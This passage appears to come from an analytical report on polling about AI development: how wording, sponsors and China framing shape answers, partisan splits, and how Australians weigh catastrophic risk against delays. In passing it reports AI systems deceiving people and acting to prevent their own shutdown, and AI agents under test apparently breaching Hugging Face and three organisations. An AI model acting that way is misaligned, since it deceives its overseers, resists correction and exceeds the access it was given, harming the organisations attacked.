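Bryson Gillette also reports that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted to hold superhuman AI back or never build it, compared with 49% of those who scored low. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already thought of AI as dangerous would have done well on those items, so the scores partly reflect attitudes toward AI as well as knowledge of it. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually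 open to development, with 46% supporting it without restrictions.

### What has changed since 2018

In a 2018 survey, 41% of Americans supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*). The 64% who said AI was moving too fast in 2026 are not evidence that the public has since turned against it, because a person can support AI and still think it is moving too fast, and none of the polls on pace repeated Zhang and Dafoe's question. For the same reason, the drop in the share who said "too fast", from 72% in 2023 to 64% in 2026, doesn't show that people have become less cautious.

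We can measure change only where a pollster has repeated a question. Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought it did, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Comparing the latest figure only with 2025 shows a sharp rise in negative views but misses the similar fall over the previous two years.

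Over roughly the same period as Gallup's second rise, Quinnipiac University found that the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives grew from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of that increase may have come from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4 points. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. That is barely more than the change of almost 5 points that chance alone could produce if the 2025 poll had a margin of error similar to the 2026 poll's 3.3 points. Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI grew by 7 points in two years, to 63%.

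The Annenberg survey is the best designed of these for measuring change, because the same 1,241 people answered it in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. Together with the Quinnipiac and Gallup results, these findings are consistent with public opinion of AI worsening between the spring of 2025 and early 2026 and then changing little, but the three organisations asked different questions.

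Opinion did move on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The increase was about the same among people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain it. Electricity bills and water use may have been the reason, since most opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll cited both. People can oppose a local data centre for these reasons without having a view on how fast AI should develop.

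### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents, which it had been testing, had probably carried out the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Such news might make more people want AI slowed down.

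Annenberg's summer survey cannot test this because it ended on 19 July, only three days after the first disclosure. The two YouGov polls with matching answer options are a better comparison, since one ended on 1 June and the other began on 25 July. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly went from 65% to 63%. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the earlier poll (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and about 3.3 for the later one, so the true change was somewhere between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large immediate jump is therefore unlikely.

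That comparison doesn't cover anything after July, including Anthropic's disclosure and the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack in late August. AP-NORC's September poll was late enough to capture a reaction, but there is no published earlier figure to compare with its 64%. Pew found 63% in February, before any of these events, but it offered a "not sure" option, which would have lowered its figure. The polls therefore show no sign of a rise in the share who think AI is moving too fast, but they could have missed a moderate one.

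People may instead have become more worried about a particular danger. In the October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The incidents could have put hacking at the top, but this is harder to judge because the pollsters didn't ask the same question in the spring. People who already thought AI was moving too fast could also have become more convinced of it, which a question with three answers would not show.

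### Democrats and Republicans

More Democrats than Republicans took the cautious position in each of these polls. On pace and regulation, though, most Republicans took it too.

| Attitude | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov (2026), 9–11 May | 77% | 68% |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, 25–27 July | 68% | 56% |
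| AI is moving too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March | 49% | 28% |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH, October | 63% | 47% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University, March | 88% | 59% |

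In the Annenberg survey, the parties were 5 points apart on AI's likely impact but 22 points apart on regulation, so much of the disagreement may be about government. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation, and with a Republican president in office, those who say the government has done too little are also criticising their own side. Even so, the share of Republicans who said this rose from 53% to 58% between the two Annenberg surveys, about as much as the Democratic share did.

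The gap between Republicans and Democrats on the pace of AI may have widened over the summer. Between the two matching YouGov polls, the share who said AI was advancing too fast fell by 10 points among Republicans and 3 points among Democrats. President Trump has argued that slowing AI would give China an advantage, as the Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times, and some Republican voters may have come to agree. But Republicans make up about a third of YouGov's sample, so chance could produce a change of about 8 points. AP-NORC found an even wider gap in September, but it used a different panel and question.

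Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better.

Party seems to matter less when the question is about holding back the most advanced AI. In the FLI survey, Democrats and Republicans both chose heavily regulated development most often. People who wanted to hold superhuman AI back or never build it were ideologically similar to adults overall. But Republicans were overrepresented in the small group that wanted development to go ahead, making up 47% of it.

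## How wording and competing concerns change the answer

In 2023 polls, the share of Americans who wanted AI slowed down ranged from 33% to 82%, according to *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. Opinion is unlikely to have swung 49 points within a few months, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters asked.

### How a question can produce its answer

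The 33% who wanted AI slowed come from a poll by the firm Public First, which let people say that AI should continue at about the same pace. In that poll, 39% chose this option and 11% wanted AI accelerated. Many pollsters leave out the middle option. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, 1,053 people had to say whether AI progress should "be going faster" or "be going slower", and 83% said slower. Among Public First's respondents who wanted a change of pace, a similar share, 75%, wanted a slower one. But the 83% probably includes many people who would have chosen the current pace if they could. Others wanted only a slight slowdown. When the institute asked the same people whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 50% agreed, so at least 33% of them had chosen "slower" without agreeing to that.

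The wording of an option can also make it more attractive. The 82% came from an AI Policy Institute question that offered the choices "We should go slowly and deliberately" and "We should speed up development". Hardly anyone wants a powerful technology developed without deliberation, so the first option appeals even to people with no view on pace. The way a survey describes the technology can also affect answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. That April, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults and found that 48% expected this. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase led people to imagine hostile machines, but its own survey also offered finer gradations of good and harm, which may explain part of the difference.

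Some questions combine two claims. In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 71% said that AI's potential risks are greater than its benefits and that we should err on the side of caution. The other 29% said that too much caution would make us less likely to get the benefits. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm but still wants caution can't answer accurately. A person could also easily believe both statements, since someone who favours caution can admit that it has drawbacks.

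Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Neither statement came with a counterargument or a drawback. When the same people chose between government oversight and a lighter approach, between 62% and 78% chose oversight. Agreement bias may account for some of that difference, though an off switch is easier to support than a government review. The bias has limits, since in the institute's earlier survey only 24% agreed that it didn't matter to them whether AI had generated what they were reading or watching, and 66% disagreed.

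Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. In the June poll, respondents had read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control before they reached the 24th question, which asked whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI. We would expect that to raise concern, but 56% were concerned and 18% were excited, close to the 58% and 17% in the institute's earlier survey, which asked almost the same question second. These figures show no sign of a large order effect, though a real fall in concern between the two surveys could have hidden one. The share who were "mostly" concerned did rise from 26% to 34%, and either the earlier questions or news between the surveys could have caused that.

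People also answer questions they have never thought about. Rethink Priorities warns that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions", with no real attitude behind them. Numerical estimates seem especially prone to this. AI Impacts notes that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, which used a different format. A change in format would not produce such a large gap if respondents had settled beliefs.

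Support for a pause in some kinds of AI development varied much less. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour after telling respondents that technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one. One version said that more than 1,000 had signed. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. This more neutral wording lowered support by 7 to 10 points, to 51%, which was still about twice the 25% opposed.

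### When caution means losing ground to China

When American pollsters attach a price to caution, they most often use competition with China.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the country, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 the rapid one. The pollsters drew their 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file rather than from a panel of people who had signed up for surveys. However, voters could choose the careful approach and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

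Mentioning China may change who is cautious. In that poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour speed. But when Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 voters in May whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, the older group was more cautious, with 88% choosing the public interest compared with 66% of the younger group. Older voters may worry more than younger ones about both AI and China.

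In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026, Americans wanted AI slowed rather than stopped, but most also said the country needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. Someone can hold both views if they think America's lead is large enough to give some of it up, or that China would slow down too. Otherwise the views conflict, and asking about each separately cannot show which one people would give up.

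In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute. According to Vox, five questions included the argument that it is better for America to build advanced AI than for China to, and a majority rejected it each time. In the one example for which Vox gives figures, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind, and 14% disagreed.

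The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from the same poll that voters were not concerned about falling behind China, but people without that concern would have little reason to want the restriction. They may prefer to stay ahead by holding China back instead of speeding up at home. The June 2026 poll is consistent with this interpretation, as 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries.

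The result changes when a question presents China's lead as a consequence of caution rather than just a risk. Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead". They chose the frontier by 43% to 35%. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66% preferred limits on rapid AI development. Raising the prospect of Chinese leadership weakened that support, but still only a minority favored rapid development.

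Most Americans therefore still choose care over speed when a pollster mentions China, but it is much less clear that they would let China take the lead.

### Bans, standards and objections

The AI Policy Institute tested other concerns besides competition with China in a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026. Some questions gave an argument for and against a single proposal. Others were forced-choice questions, which asked respondents to pick one of two or more opposed statements or answer "not sure". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) compares the results.

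| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
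| No new local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No new local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. At least 42% of respondents chose a ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards. They seem to have wanted some control over AI and chosen the ban when it was the only form of control offered. The same may be true of some of the 64% who backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The overall ranking was still consistent, with most respondents preferring mandatory standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation.

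The institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but several pairings in the table are less balanced. The description of mandatory standards included preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. The description of no regulation included users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, but no benefit, such as faster medical research.

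Questions that gave each side an argument provide better evidence. After reading the argument that mandatory safety tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% supported the tests and 13% opposed them. A formal review process had 65% support, and government testing for national security risks had 59%. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The opposing arguments may explain part of that gap, though the proposals and panels also differed.

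In the June poll, a majority supported government checks before release under every wording, but a ban had majority support under only some wordings. None of the questions included a drawback that respondents would notice in their own lives, such as a more expensive service or a longer wait for a new drug.

### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for limits on AI. In 2023 it said its role was to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act, so there is good reason to be suspicious of its survey questions.

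The best test so far comes from three 2024 polls that described the same California bill in different ways. The bill, SB 1047, would have introduced safety requirements for developers of large AI models.

In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 59% of respondents supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The poll included both supporters' warnings about cyber attacks and biological weapons and opponents' complaints about red tape and fearmongering.

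The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a rival poll. The American Prospect reported that respondents read that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of California. The *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024) reports that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The Chamber defended the wording as taken directly from the bill.

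The institute then wrote a new set of questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than 6 in 10 supported the bill. This result, from wording that both sides accepted, was close to the institute's earlier one and more than 30 points above the Chamber's. This is only one bill, but it counts against the idea that the institute gets its majorities by slanting the questions. The gap also shows that a hostile description can turn a majority into a minority when few people know the proposal.

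Elsewhere we can compare the institute's results with those of pollsters that do not campaign on AI.

| Subject | AI Policy Institute | Pollster with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: 56% concerned, 18% excited | Pew Research Center (2026): 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Priority for policy, May–June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: 69% safety review, 19% AI opportunity | Fox News: 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
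| Pause on some AI development, 2023 | AI Impacts: 49% support, 25% oppose | Rethink Priorities, on YouGov's polls: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Working with other countries, May–June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: 55% support, 26% oppose | Fox News: 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |

On the first three subjects, the institute's respondents were no more cautious overall than other pollsters'. Fewer of them supported a pause, probably because the institute asked about a "legally enforced" one. Pew found fewer people excited, but it also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did.

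The exception is working with other countries. The institute's figure is 68% when "not sure" answers are excluded, compared with 51% in the Fox poll. The institute asked about shared safety standards and compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, while Fox offered acting independently as the alternative. Both questions are reasonable, but advocates for treaties have a reason to cite the institute's higher figure.

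Sponsors probably have more influence by choosing what to ask and publicise than by slanting the wording. The institute's June report puts the 86% support for an off switch on its cover, although that figure comes from one of the poll's easiest questions to agree with. Sponsored polls still deserve some weight, because the Fox and Pew results show much the same caution.

### How often people think about AI

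Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting, and how high they rank it. AI's salience was low in 2023, when fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the most important problem facing the country, according to AI Impacts. When Fox asked voters about AI directly in May 2026, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. AI may have become much more prominent by then, but asking about an issue by name also measures something different from asking people to name one themselves.

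Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov had included AI in a list of possible causes the year before, about 17% chose it. AI's share was higher with a list even though people picked fewer causes, which partly explains why climate change's share was lower, at 38%. Either AI does not occur to many people until someone suggests it, or they think of it but don't mention it for fear of looking silly.

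The results in the United States were similar. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, 4% of adults picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% picked nuclear war. About 72% said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, though probably few of them worried about it much day to day. Yet 70% of adults in the Rethink Priorities poll wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

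People who rank AI below other problems may still take its dangers seriously. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of that group, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. One person commented, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some of these people might support strict rules for AI, because they were objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

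Extinction is also a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested three messages on each of six themes with 1,063 Americans, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last.

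The researchers work to mobilise the public on AI risk and argue for campaigning on everyday harms, so the result suits their argument. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so an extinction message could move people and still lose to one about their children. Each theme had three messages, so one badly written sentence can lower the average, as happened with mental health. The test doesn't show that people think extinction is impossible or that they wouldn't want the government to prevent it.

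### Support that is broad but weak

Support for AI regulation could be like support for lift inspections, which is real even though nobody campaigns on it and many people form the opinion only when asked. Few people think about lift inspections, but if a pollster asked whether a city should inspect its lifts, nearly everyone would say yes, and most would be angry to learn that it had stopped.

Some evidence suggests that the public's caution reflects real attitudes. Most people supported oversight even after reading arguments against it. If they had no attitudes, we would expect them to follow whichever side the question favoured. Answers in the Rethink Priorities poll were also consistent with each other, as people who worried more about AI or expected more harm from it were more likely to support a pause. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, the share who were more concerned than excited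 stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey from 2023 to 2026. This is only limited evidence that attitudes are stable, because individuals could change their minds in both directions without moving the total.

Unprompted answers are more convincing. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 American adults spoke into a microphone about how they felt about AI, with no list of answers to choose from. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries included the lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

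Weak support still affects politics differently from strong support. The California polls suggest that opponents can turn people against a particular bill by describing its costs, even if those people like the general idea. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research showing that elites and institutions influence policy more than popular opinion does when the public pays little attention to an issue. A politician who votes against AI safety testing may go against most of her voters yet lose very few of their votes.

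## How much risk people say they would accept

Polls on the pace of AI do not ask respondents whether they would accept a stated chance of disaster. Asking this can distinguish Ruth from Martin, who both said "slow down" but for different reasons. If a pollster asks them to assume a 10% chance of harm, Ruth will choose fast development and Martin will not, because only he is risk averse.

A pollster has to state the harm and the benefit as well as the chance of harm, or respondents will supply their own. Even then, an answer shows only whether a person's risk tolerance is above or below the stated chance. To tell whether she is also risk averse, the pollster has to compare the average values of the gamble and the safe option, which is easy for dollars and much harder for lives. Respondents must also accept the stated chance, because someone who privately thinks it is 40% will answer based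 on that figure.

Many surveys that put a number on AI risk ask only how likely people think a disaster is, not how much risk they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to rate, on a slider from 0% to 100%, how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event chose from ranges of probability, and their median answer before the event was 40–60%.

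### The Australian survey

The University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) comes closer to measuring risk tolerance. The university first ran it in January and February 2024 with 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel. The researchers set quotas for gender, age and state, then used census data to adjust the results for education as well.

That first survey was mostly about perceived risk. About 8 in 10 respondents agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59% of Americans in Rethink Priorities' survey. About 1 in 3 thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message poll, only 25% said that AI presented a risk of extinction in the next 20 years.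 Agreeing that there is a risk should be easier than agreeing that extinction is moderately likely, so we would expect Roy Morgan's figure to be the higher one. The shorter period may explain some of the difference, but neither question gave respondents a numerical probability.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported a 2025 survey that asked 933 Australians about several trade-offs. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years. In a separate question, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

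The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a technical report from November 2025 as the source of the figures. Noetel's article does not give the full questions or explain how the university recruited or weighted these respondents. The margin of error for 933 respondents is at least 3.2 points. The researchers also have a point of view. Noetel argues for mandatory safety testing, and the 2024 survey's funding came from the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI a grave danger.

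Noetel's article also leaves "catastrophe" undefined. He co-wrote *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 272 experts rated AI's dangers. Its examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in losses. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an average loss of $1 billion, which would be a tiny price for solving climate change. A 1% chance of extinction would be far worse. Unless SARA's respondents all had the same harm in mind, their answers are not directly comparable.

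### What the trade-offs imply

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, and a woman who expects to live another 40 years cares only about how long she lives. A 1% chance of catastrophe shortens her expected life by 0.4 years, while a 99% chance of 20 extra years lengthens it by 19.8. If she is risk neutral, she should accept the gamble at any risk below one in three.

A respondent who refuses a 1% risk may be very risk averse about her own life, but she may also be thinking of other people. She might count everyone who would never be born, or object to anyone risking the lives of billions of people who had no say. She might also doubt that the risk would be as low as 1%. Only 23% of SARA's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so this doubt may have been common among the rest.

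Noetel presents the result as evidence of caution, but about half the respondents did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. The margin of error is at least 3 points, so we cannot tell whether people who would refuse that risk outnumber the rest of the population. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse the 1% risk. They might have thought the benefits justified an exception, or they might have had chatbots and medical software in mind for one question and far more powerful systems for the other.

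The 10-year delay is much easier to accept. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save 4.5% of 8 billion people, or 360 million lives, on average. A risk-neutral person could easily think that worth a 10-year wait, though her answer would also depend on what she expected to miss in that time. As in Fischhoff and colleagues' 1978 study, respondents gave up nothing by asking for more safety.

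The response to the 50-year delay is more informative, because many of the adults who agreed to it would not live to see the benefits. They must care a good deal about later generations or expect little from advanced AI. Noetel gives no exact figure, but if a majority agreed, support was less than 30 points lower than for the 10-year delay. So most people who would wait 10 years would apparently also wait 50. The published results do not show how long a delay would have to be before most people refused it.

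### As safe as flying

Noetel's best-known claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect it to be. His standard is aviation, which has a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day. That is about five Dreamliners carrying 330 people each, which is why he compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

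The article does not show how he arrived at 4,000. It cites forecasts by people with proven records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. These match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers brought together subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and offered prizes, hoping the two groups would converge, but they did not.

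*Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source from You On AI Field Guide, reports that the superforecasters' median estimates of the probability by 2100 were about 2% for an AI catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3.9%, although Saeri and colleagues put the tournament's extinction figure at roughly 3%.

We can reproduce Noetel's multiple from these forecasts with three assumptions: a world population of 8 billion, 75 years until 2100, and a death toll of one tenth of humanity in any catastrophe short of extinction. One tenth was the smallest toll that the tournament counted as a catastrophe. On the superforecasters' figures, the calculation has four steps:

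1. Extinction has a 0.4% chance of killing 8 billion people, which is 32 million deaths on average.
2. A lesser catastrophe has a 1.6% chance (2% minus 0.4%) of killing 800 million, which is 12.8 million deaths on average.
3. The total of 44.8 million, spread over 75 years, is about 600,000 deaths a year.
4. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths a year gives about 4,000.

Applying the same steps to the experts' forecasts gives a multiple between 28,000 and 34,000, depending on which extinction figure we use. Noetel says AI experts put the risk 30,000 times higher than aviation's. He may have used a different method, but this one is unlikely to have reproduced both of his figures by chance.

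### Whether the comparison holds

A risk per flight, a yearly death toll and a risk by 2100 are in different units, so we cannot simply divide one by another. Noetel's two aviation figures are consistent, because 150 deaths a year at a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight implies 4.5 billion passenger trips a year, roughly what the world's airlines carry. Converting the AI forecasts into deaths per year puts them in the same unit as the yearly aviation toll.

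The multiple is still an average over all of humanity, including people who never fly. Six hundred thousand deaths a year among 8 billion people is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. Someone who takes 10 flights a year has a 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a crash, so AI is about 225 times as dangerous as flying for her. The five Dreamliners are also a worldwide figure, although Noetel describes them as the risk Australians face. Australia's share of the 600,000 would be about 2,000 deaths a year, or six Dreamliners.

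The figure of 600,000 deaths a year is an average, and no one expects that many people to die every year. The superforecasters' figures imply a 98% chance of no catastrophe by 2100 and a 2% chance of one that kills between 800 million people and everyone. A risk-neutral person would consider this as bad as daily plane crashes with the same average toll, but many people would not. Some would find the crashes worse because they are certain, and others would dread the small chance of extinction more.

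Changing the definition of catastrophe has an even larger effect. If a catastrophe killed only 1 million people, a 2% chance by 2100 would amount to an average of 267 deaths a year, less than twice aviation's toll. But smaller catastrophes are also more likely. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if nobody took extra precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

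That caution also applies to Noetel's comparison. The aviation figures come from accident records, but the AI figures are people's judgements about something that has never happened, and these judgements vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the tournament's forecasters by how well they predicted other people's forecasts. The superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

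In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others declined for the same reason, the medians would be too high.

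Noetel's conclusion that the forecast risk from AI is much higher than aviation's is still fairly secure, though the exact multiple is uncertain. For AI to match aviation's average toll, the 2% forecast would have to be 4,000 times too high, with a true risk of 1 in 200,000 by 2100. People who consider an AI catastrophe practically impossible may believe the risk is that low, but no forecast Noetel cites comes close.

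It is less clear that 94% of Australians hold AI to that standard. "Expect" could mean that they predict AI will be as safe as flying or that they insist on it. Few people would choose a lower standard if a higher one required no sacrifice, and many of those who want AI to be as safe as flying also drive, which is much more dangerous. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), aviation experts agreed on an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion, but no major jurisdiction has publicly set one for AI.

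### Telling 5% from 0.5%

The trade-offs in SARA depend on respondents understanding how different 5% is from 0.5%. If they read the two figures only as "a small chance" and "a smaller chance", the 80% who accepted a delay were agreeing that less risk is better than more.

People have trouble with small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews evidence that they generally see "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", though they are equal. Some also think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is bigger. For risks below 1%, frequencies may be clearer than percentages with decimals. A pollster could describe SARA's delay as cutting the risk from 50 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, which makes the tenfold difference easier to see.

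People find it even harder to produce a small probability themselves. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public as part of the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if it asked for a percentage. If it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. In a forum discussion of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter attributed the drop mainly to the examples. Another expected it to persist without them, because people usually see odds in connection with rare events such as winning the lottery.

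The method that reproduces Noetel's multiple converts an extinction risk of 5% into about 5.3 million deaths a year, some 36,000 times aviation's toll. It converts a risk of 1 in 15 million into about seven deaths a year, which would make AI safer than flying. The public's own estimates can therefore put AI above or below the aviation standard, depending on the format of the question. Other formats don't allow small nonzero answers. The slider in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* moved in steps of 1%, so someone who believed the risk was 0.5% had to choose either 0% or 1%.

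SARA's respondents had an easier task, because they only had to read the probabilities. To test whether people use those probabilities in their answers, a pollster could split the sample into three groups. One would see the original cut from 5% to 0.5%, another a cut from 5% to 4%, and the last a cut from 0.5% to 0.05%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, these cuts would save 360 million, 80 million and 36 million lives on average. People who understood the figures should be most willing to wait for the first cut. If about 80% of each group accepted the same 10-year delay, they would probably be responding to the idea of a safer technology and ignoring the size of the cut.

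The same test would work for the 1% question. Some of those who refused may have weighed 1% against the benefits and decided it was too high. Others might refuse any risk of catastrophe, even 0.001%. Answers about a single probability cannot distinguish these groups.

If people were ignoring the numbers, the results would still show that most Australians are willing to wait a decade for AI they are told is much safer. But a regulator could not use the results to set the maximum acceptable risk at 1%, or at any other figure.

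### Evidence from one country

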